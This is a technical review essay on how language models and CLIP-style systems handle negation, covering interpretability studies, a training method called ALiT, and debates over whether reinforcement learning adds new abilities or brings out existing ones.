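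In long sessions, a model may have to obey a rule that it read many thousands of words earlier. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a scripted session in which they traced a fault in a web application. Near the start, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident.

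Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while always including the required incident number. Of the four models for which Gamage had results for individual rules, three followed requirements significantly better than prohibitions. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 sessions. Repeating the rules during the session restored compliance in models that had begun to break them. These results concern only formatting, and bullet points suit long reports, so models might follow prohibitions on content more or less reliably.

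Gamage attributes the decline to attention, arguing that the file of rules receives a smaller share of it as text accumulates. This is hard to accept as a complete explanation, because the models kept following the requirements, which were in the same file and equally far back. A simpler possibility is that the model could copy the incident number from its earlier replies, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no text to copy. Gemma 4 31B resisted the decline, although it also uses attention and read the same file. Gamage suspects that this resistance comes from its weights or its training.

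## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model answers "Madrid" to the question of what is not the capital of Spain, the "not" may have had no effect on its prediction, or it may have lowered the probability of "Madrid" without lowering it enough. The answer is the same in both cases. With open models, whose weights are public, researchers can tell which happened by recording the vectors inside the network and changing some of them to see how the prediction changes. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that, in the models they examined, "not" nearly always affected the prediction, but often too weakly to change the answer.

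### Sensitivity and accuracy

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues tested six base models with about 7 billion parameters each. They worded 162 questions in four ways, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is", where the right answer is "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is", where the right answer is "dog".

Accuracy on the negated prompts is the share for which the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "frog". Sensitivity compares the two prompts in a pair. It is the share of pairs for which

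P(dog | not) / P(frog | not) > P(dog | indeed) / P(frog | indeed),

so it records only whether "not" moved the odds in the right direction.

| Base model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
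| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Suppose a model assigns "frog" 100 times the probability of "dog" after "indeed" and three times the probability after "not". It has responded strongly to the negation but still gets the question wrong. High sensitivity is easy to achieve, though, because a drop from 100 times to 90 would also count.

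"Dog" is only one of many correct animals, so a model might have ranked another one higher. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below the affirmative scores.

These results also show that the models can partly register "not". This refines the simple formula for NeQA, in which a model either registers the negation and reverses its answer or misses it completely.

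### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues then traced the computation in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which each have 32 layers. They wanted to know whether a model lists animals and suppresses the amphibians, or builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours mammals and birds.

In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from the vector at that position whether the prompt was negated. This shows that the information was present there, but not that the model used it.

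The evidence for the next step is stronger because it comes from ablation. The researchers blocked attention a few layers at a time, so that the final position could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply when they blocked it around layer 14, so attention in the middle layers was bringing the final position information that the model needed for its answer.

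They converted the output of these attention layers directly into scores for words to see what the layers contributed. The output favoured "solid" when the prompt said "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Another language model searched the ten most favoured words in each of nine layers and found at least one that fitted the negated phrase for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the most suppressed words, it found one related to the original concept for more than 30% of the prompts.

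Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models do both but mainly build a negated representation. The 80% figure is generous, since checking 90 words per prompt gives many chances of a match. It would be more informative if they had also searched the affirmative prompts.

In the last step, feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 raise the probability of suitable answers. On a prompt to name operating systems that are not open source, one component at layer 21 favoured "Windows" and ".exe". But the researchers found components like this for only 8 of the 20 or so prompts they inspected by hand, so this part of the account is the least certain.

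### Attention that favours the wrong answer

Blocking attention around layer 17 of Llama instead raised accuracy on the negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues call the attention heads responsible "shortcut" heads, because they promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

When the researchers blocked attention in every layer from the 17th onwards, Llama's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. The table's last column gives the results for all six models, each with the starting layer that worked best. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts hardly changed. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the starting layer on the same prompts they used to measure the gain.

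Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' poor accuracy to this late attention, but blocking it removed only 18% to 38% of the errors. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, even though they only had to rank one word above another. The shortcut heads therefore cause some of the errors, but there must be other causes.

An accuracy near 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. To check, the researchers tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during pre-training. Its accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, while it was sensitive to negation from an early stage. A model that was only guessing would not show that drop. The likelier explanation is that OLMo 2 learned that amphibians go with frogs before it learned to give "not" enough weight. This is the same order of learning used to explain NeQA's U-shaped curve,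 here within a single model whose architecture never changed.

### How instruction-tuned models avoid "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues looked inside four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions were harder in one respect than prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian", because they didn't name what the model must avoid. For example, "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain the word "Madrid".

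They ran each model on both versions of a question and copied some internal values from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, information about "not" first reached the words that name the relation, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. It then moved from those and other words to the final position in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the final position had almost no effect. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, found the same order. Negation was first combined with information about the relation, instead of switching the answer at a late stage.

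At the final position, the change caused by "not" was similar across questions with different answers. Subtracting the average change at layer 24 returned Gemma 3 12B to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. At this stage, the model seems to have a general signal that the question is negated, but not yet a particular alternative answer. The evidence is much weaker for the other two model families. The same subtraction restored the original answer in 12% of cases in Qwen3.5, up from 1%, and made no difference in Llama at the layer tested.

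In the later layers, the signal leads to three changes:

- Some attention heads draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". When Gemma avoided its original answer, one such head's attention to the corresponding word fell from 36% to 9%.
- Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some neurons in the feed-forward networks favour particular answers, such as "Paris", and they tend to favour the same ones whatever the original answer was.

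To test whether these components mattered, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had without the negation. This moved Gemma's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% for the same number of random components. The chosen components contribute to the effect of "not", but restoring them leaves most of that effect in place.

When the researchers doubled the changes that negation caused in the neurons, the original answer became far less likely and the alternative became slightly less likely, so the neurons do more than promote an alternative.

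### When the correction is too weak or points the wrong way

This mechanism should fail in two situations. If the model strongly favours "Madrid", the usual reduction may not be enough to prevent that answer. If its habitual alternative is "Paris", it will promote the one wrong answer to "What is not the capital of France?"

The models' answers fit both predictions. They repeated confident answers more often, though the strength of this tendency varied by model. They also repeated an answer more often when it was their most common reply to negated questions of that type. This held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and data set, including those with the two commercial models.

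Some of the difference in the second pattern would appear even if the model had no habit. The researchers identified each model's most common reply from the same answers they were analysing, so each repeat of an answer made it more likely to count as the most common. The model's internal preferences are better evidence of a habit. Within each type of answer, "not" shifted these preferences in a similar direction whatever the original answer was, and that direction favoured the model's most common reply.

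When Gemma failed, the same changes occurred but were smaller. In the head where attention fell to 9% in successful cases, it fell only to 17% in failures. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons made the model abandon its original answer in 41% of 606 failures. Blocking the information that five retrieval heads took from words like "Spain" did so in only 5%. A stronger correction therefore helps, but doubling it still left most failures in place.

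The link with confidence is also less clear than the account suggests. If confident answers survive because the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval heads should support the original answer more on questions the model later fails. Yoon and colleagues found no such difference in three of the models, and in Gemma 3 4B the heads supported the original answer less on those questions.

### Training the model to correct itself more strongly

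Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, adaptive logit inversion training (ALiT). A logit is the score a network gives to a token before converting the scores into probabilities. For the first token of the answer, the method takes the logits without and with the negation and exaggerates the difference between them:

target = original + β (negated − original).

With β = 1, the target is what the model already does when it reads the negated question. The method uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer first led the next-highest token.

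Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 without the negation. With it, "Madrid" scores 9 and "Paris" scores 8, so "Madrid" still wins. "Madrid" originally led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. This requires β = 8/3, which gives targets of about 7.3 for "Madrid" and 11.3 for "Paris". A larger original lead requires a larger reversal. Training moves the model towards these targets and penalises changes to its answers on ordinary questions.

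The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested it on new questions from the same source.

| Training | Answer changes under negation | Changed answer is of the right type | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Imitation | 96.8% | 100% | 8.0% |
| Penalty on the original answer | 99.9% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
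| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

On the five other data sets, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 85.0%, and 97.6% of the new answers were of the right type. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, and the average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

On the new PopQA questions, the side effects of imitation and DPO were stronger than on the other data sets. After imitation, a single reply made up on average 92% of the answers to each type of question. After DPO, most of the changed answers were of the wrong type, although the preferred answers in training were of the right type, such as another capital. DPO rewards a larger gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Training can widen that gap just by making "Madrid" extremely unlikely, without making any other city likely.

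ALiT did not remove the habit. In a separate breakdown, when the original answer was also the model's most common reply, ALiT raised the share of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. For the remaining questions, it raised the share from 53% to 67%. Both 40% and 67% are well below ALiT's overall results of 96.6% and 85.0%, so the breakdown must cover different questions or weight them differently.

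The results are good evidence that a transformer can learn to handle these questions much better without losing other abilities. They are weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because Yoon and colleagues did not compare ALiT with a version that used the same margin for every question. The improvement may come from strengthening the model's existing response to "not", regardless of whether the correction depends on confidence. The researchers also trained only one model, and the other data sets used the same four ways of expressing negation.

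### A smaller model, GPT-2

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for a negation mechanism in the smallest version of GPT-2. It used 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, built from eight templates about subjects such as capitals, jobs and abilities. Each pair's score was log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated), where t is a target word, and any score above zero counted as a failure. By this measure, GPT-2 failed on 100% of the sentences about capitals and 60% of those about abilities.

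That rule makes sense only if the target makes the negated sentence true. If the target after "The capital of France is not" were "Paris", a positive score would be correct, because "Paris" should become less likely. Al Mofael and colleagues don't make clear which kind of target they used, so the failure rates are hard to interpret.

Their finding about where the model processes negation depends less on the sign of the score. A few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 affected the score much more than random heads did, for all five forms of negation they tested, including "never" and "can't". But on 360 more natural sentence pairs, switching off eight of these heads only lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, the opposite direction from the effect in the templates. This gives little reason to think that the mechanism matters outside the templates, although they treat it as a smaller effect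 of the same mechanism.

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues report a weaker result for the same model. They find that GPT-2 Small fails to encode formal logical negation and scores close to chance on artificial test sentences. The heads in layers 4 to 6 may respond to negating words without reversing the statement's meaning. The larger models also process negation largely in their middle layers, but there is much stronger evidence that they use it.

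### Where the two main accounts disagree

Zhou and colleagues think a model processes negation adequately until a competing mechanism overrides the result. Yoon and colleagues think the correction itself is the problem, because it can be too weak and doesn't depend on which answer is forbidden. Zhou's group also thinks the model derives its alternative answer from the negated concept, as with "solid" from "not a gas", while Yoon's group thinks it falls back on a default answer.

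Both accounts could be right for the questions each study used. "Gas" has natural opposites that a model can learn, whereas "Madrid" has none, so a default city may be the best answer the model can produce in a single pass. The late attention that promotes "frog" and the incompletely weakened retrieval of "Madrid" could also be largely the same process, described differently. Zhou and colleagues studied base models and Yoon and colleagues studied instruction-tuned ones, so the difference may come from post-training. Both studies included Llama 3.1 8B, and running both sets of questions on its base and instruction-tuned versions would test this.

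Laubrock provides some evidence about what instruction tuning changes. He built hybrids of OLMo 2 from the lower layers of the base model and the upper layers of the instruction-tuned one. With eight layers from the base model, the hybrid judged negated statements as well as the instruction-tuned model did. With 16, the improvement from instruction tuning disappeared. So the crucial changes were in layers 9 to 16. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on OLMo 2, blocking attention worked best from layer 21 onwards. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have improved how the middle layers process the negated statement, not just suppressed the late shortcut heads. The two experiments used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

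Neither account has much direct evidence from large deployed models. The largest model that either group examined internally has 12 billion parameters, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of commercial models. Commercial models also often give the same answer when a prompt is negated, but this behaviour could have a different internal cause.

Written reasoning could also change how a model handles "not". Both groups studied how a model produces an immediate answer. A model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has put the forbidden answer in the text, where later forward passes can use it to exclude Madrid. Yoon and colleagues think people do something similar, by recalling the original meaning and then ruling it out. But writing "Madrid" could also make the model more likely to repeat it, and neither group tested which effect is stronger.

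### Can transformers represent negation?

The most direct evidence that language models can process "not" comes from translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two versions, then added or subtracted this average at a single layer while the model translated other sentences.

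In six instruction-tuned models, adding the average vector from the English sentences negated an affirmative sentence in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the source language. Subtracting it removed a negation in 77% to 99% of cases. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese express negation quite differently, so the models must have represented something more general than the word "not".

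The vector affected meaning as well as wording. The models had translated some negated Chinese sentences without a separate negating word, for example by using "unwilling". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of these 44 cases, turning "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate". But translating a negation doesn't require working out what else would be true, which is the hard part of answering "What is not the capital of Spain?"

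Trained transformers represent negation, and changing that representation changes what they write, so the general claim that they cannot represent it is false. But they don't necessarily use the representation in every task. A Qwen3 base model judged all of Laubrock's negated statements correctly, while one of about the same size got only 56% of Zhou and colleagues' negated prompts right.

The transformer architecture could still make these errors more likely without making them unavoidable, because copying an association from "amphibian" to "frog" may be easier for the model to learn than combining "not" with "amphibian". To test that, researchers would have to train a different architecture on the same data and compare the errors. These studies also dealt almost entirely with single negations in short sentences, so they don't show how well the same mechanisms would work when several negations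 interact.

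## Does post-training add an ability or bring out one already there?

Instruction tuning corrected OLMo 2's answers to negated statements, seemingly by bringing out an ability that pre-training had largely built. Researchers disagree about how often post-training works this way. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

The answer determines how well a forecaster can predict a model's limits from the failures of its base model. If post-training only brings out existing abilities, the model will still lack whatever pre-training failed to teach, and a thorough test of the base model will reveal those gaps. If post-training can add abilities, even a thorough test provides little evidence about the models that developers will build from that base.

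### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%.

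These were preferences between replies to requests such as planning a trip, so they provide little evidence about harder skills. Critics, including Lambert, have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more post-training than the hypothesis suggests.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the hypothesis more precise. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and then measures how much shorter the program can be if it may use a model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Programs of only 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Getting the best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes with a pre-trained model, and far less with a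 post-trained one. The pre-trained model could therefore already be made to perform that well, and post-training greatly shortened the program needed to do it.

But a short program doesn't show that the ability was already there. In plain English text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, enough to explain many procedures that a model has never learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also counted only the length of the finished program, not the work needed to find it.

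### What fine-tuning changes inside a network

If post-training brings out existing abilities, the same parts of the network should perform a task before and after it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simple memory task. A model read which object was in each of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", then had to name the contents of one box. Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

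In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy with all the other heads disabled. The same heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy in the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, so fine-tuning had mostly improved an existing mechanism. But when the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones, so training had also brought more heads into use.

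Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs. Fine-tuning usually left the old ability intact and added a thin "wrapper" that changed its output. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training a little further, restored the old behaviour. This shows that fine-tuning tends to reuse a relevant ability when there is one, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when pre-training has supplied nothing relevant.

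The answer also seems to depend on the kind of post-training. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found that reinforcement learning brought few new attention heads into use and mostly relied on existing pathways. Many more heads became active after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, or after distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one.

The evidence that the new heads improve reasoning is mixed. Switching some of them off in a small distilled model lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem in 30. In a larger model, switching some off raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The architecture already contained these heads, which are "new" only in the sense that they had not contributed to the task before.

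### Many attempts at the same problem

The most influential evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

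| Attempts | Base: A | Base: B | Base: average | Trained: A | Trained: B | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 29% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can also solve both problems, and usually does when given 100 attempts.

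Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

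A model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a series of tests.

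Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach but doesn't teach it new ones. They did not extend this conclusion to all post-training. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given, and they took this as a sign that distillation had expanded what the model could do.

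### What an average can hide

Training could add new abilities and still lower a model's average at 256 attempts, if the problems it stopped solving outnumbered the ones it started solving. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted both and found more losses than gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems a model stops solving after training, because keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones are separate effects.

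*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. During training, the model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the chance of success on a single attempt is probably around 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In the paper's experiment, most of the training did little beyond this narrowing. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, average accuracy on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

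After this training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the trained model solved a larger share of problems on difficult tests at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) than the base model did.

This weakens the inference from a falling average, but 256 failures don't prove that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Some of the gains and losses in these studies will therefore be due to chance.

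Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, mixed the two models within a single answer. The base model wrote the text, but where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the trained model's choice. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, while each model alone solved about 61%.

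The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it must already have had most of the skills. Yet the other 4% was hard to imitate. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut it to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model which choice to make in context. One could call that a new ability or better use of old ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

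### Problems the starting model never solved

*ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, on puzzles where the base model performed poorly. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better in two attempts after training than its base model did in 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training added an ability, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models.

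The clearest case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming problems. They invented a language for the solutions so that no model could have seen it in pre-training. Their starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Given those 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved all 100 problems.

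Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on these problems, for a reason that has nothing to do with architecture. GRPO, a widely used method, makes several attempts at a problem and gives attempt *i* the weight

(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + ε),

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *r̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

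Sun and colleagues got around this by first giving partial credit for each test a program passed. After about 100 training steps, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps or so, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose sharply to almost 100%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead gave the model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. The teacher may have supplied some of the new ability, so this result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view of distillation.

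The models that Sun and colleagues trained still struggled when a problem needed a qualitatively different strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by almost 70 percentage points, from a starting point of 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new approach.

### How both sides could be right

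With commercial or large open models, nobody knows exactly what pre-training covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training small transformers from scratch on artificial word problems. The pre-training problems took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve.

On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, pass@128 improved if the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

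Reinforcement learning still depended on what the model had seen in pre-training. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often the pre-training data included simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, it did, even for the hardest problems.

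*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability can produce what looks like a new ability. If a solution takes *n* steps and each is right with probability *q*, the whole solution is right with probability *q*ⁿ. With 50 steps, raising *q* from 80% to 99% takes the success rate from about 1 in 70,000 to 61%. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but in a test with any realistic number of attempts, the problem would seem to go from unsolvable to routine.

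So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as an ability. The combination is what matters for predicting what a deployed model will do, and post-training can make combinations work that almost never worked before.

### Which view fits negation?

Most of the evidence on simple negation fits the view that post-training brings out an existing ability, because base models already respond to "not" in the right direction, but too weakly.

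Pass@k would be a poor way to test this. A model that guesses at random on a true-or-false question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so almost any model would appear to have the ability. A better test would require a model to answer every question in a related set correctly in one attempt. A model that guesses has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 true-or-false questions right.

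For DeBERTa on double negation and Kassner and Schütze's model on their artificial language, further training looks more like adding an ability, because both models failed until they were trained on suitable examples. But neither study checked whether the network already represented the distinction internally, so both models might already have had an ability that the tests missed.

To show that post-training added the ability, researchers would need a base model in which the relevant negation had no effect on the odds of the right answer, no classifier could recover the difference from the activations, and worked examples in the prompt didn't help. After post-training, the model would have to handle new words and sentence types. An invented word for "not" wouldn't be enough, because training could simply attach it to the model's existing representation of "not". A cleaner experiment would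 copy the design of Zhang, Neubig and Yue by pre-training small models on text with 0%, 0.1% or 1% negated sentences, then giving them all the same post-training.

### Does either view rescue the argument from architecture?

If a post-trained model has an ability that an argument from architecture ruled out, the argument is wrong, whether post-training added the ability or brought it out.

The view that post-training only brings out existing abilities does support a weaker claim, that a model may not learn a task from reinforcement learning if its pre-training included almost nothing relevant. The experiment with 0.1% exposure suggests this, and theoretical work reviewed in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that in many cases reinforcement learning needs a base model that already covers the right answers well. This could be a serious obstacle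 for a developer, but the way to fix it is to change the data rather than the network.

A failure that survives post-training isn't necessarily caused by the architecture either. Sun and colleagues' model learned nothing about a task under one reward scheme but mastered it under another. Before concluding that the architecture is the cause, researchers would at least have to try giving partial credit, training on worked solutions and pre-training on more relevant text.

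## Are there systems whose architecture does block negation?

The best candidates are dual encoders, which turn each of two inputs into a single vector and compare only those vectors. Many search engines for images and text work this way, and they often do worse than guessing on negated queries. Their design allows them to exclude one thing, such as an elephant, and training on negated text removes many of the errors. However, a fixed number of dimensions limits how many different combinations of results they can single out, and training cannot remove that limit.

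### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, uses one network to turn a picture into a vector and another to turn a caption into a vector, both of length 1. It scores a picture and caption by the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. Training raised the scores of pictures with their own captions and lowered the scores of mismatched pairs.

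This design makes search efficient because a search engine can compute the vectors for a billion pictures once, then compute only one more for each new query. But the image network processes each picture without access to the query, so only that final multiplication combines picture and text.

To test such systems, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples with pictures, videos and chest X-rays. In the multiple-choice task, the system has to pick the true caption from four. CLIP got 39% right on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, where guessing would give 25%. (An appendix lists 16% for the same model and collection, perhaps for a different wording of the captions.)

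On a second collection, CLIP got 82% right when the true caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. The 3% is far below chance for the same reason that BERT scored 0% on the robin sentences. If a photo shows a dog and no cat, the true caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the false ones is "This image does not include a dog". A system that ignores "not" will prefer the false one because it mentions the dog.

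Larger versions of CLIP, with up to 632 million parameters, did not do clearly better. Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training captions, because people describing a picture rarely mention what is missing from it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation.

### What training on negated captions repaired

Alhamoud and colleagues tested their explanation by training CLIP further on synthetic captions. A language model wrote the captions, and an object detector checked that the objects described as absent were not in the pictures. The table shows the results on COCO. "Search" is the share of captions for which the right picture was among the top five.

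| Further training | Search, ordinary captions | Search, captions with a negation added | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| About 10 million ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| About 30 million captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| The same, plus multiple-choice training | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions cut the gap between the two kinds of search from 6.8 points to 0.7. This overstates the improvement, because each negated caption was an ordinary caption with a statement such as "There is no dog in the image" added, and a system could find the right picture by learning to ignore the addition. On the multiple-choice task, which doesn't allow that shortcut, training raised the score by 15 points without any change to the architecture, though the resulting 54% is still poor.

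The variety of the training captions also matters. ConCLIP, an earlier model, learned negation from captions built on one template. It gave all negated captions almost the same embedding, whatever object they mentioned, and did no better than CLIP on NegBench.

CLIP's text network does encode negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three CLIP models, a simple classifier applied to the fourth layer could tell negated captions from the originals with at least 99% accuracy. The information was clearer in the middle layers than in the last ones, so some of it seems to be lost before the network produces its final vector. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) had already located parts of the text network that process negation.

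Compressing a sentence into one vector doesn't necessarily destroy information about negation either. Alhamoud and colleagues also examined a text-only model that produces one vector per sentence, and its vectors clearly separated "a dog" from "no dog" and dogs from other objects.

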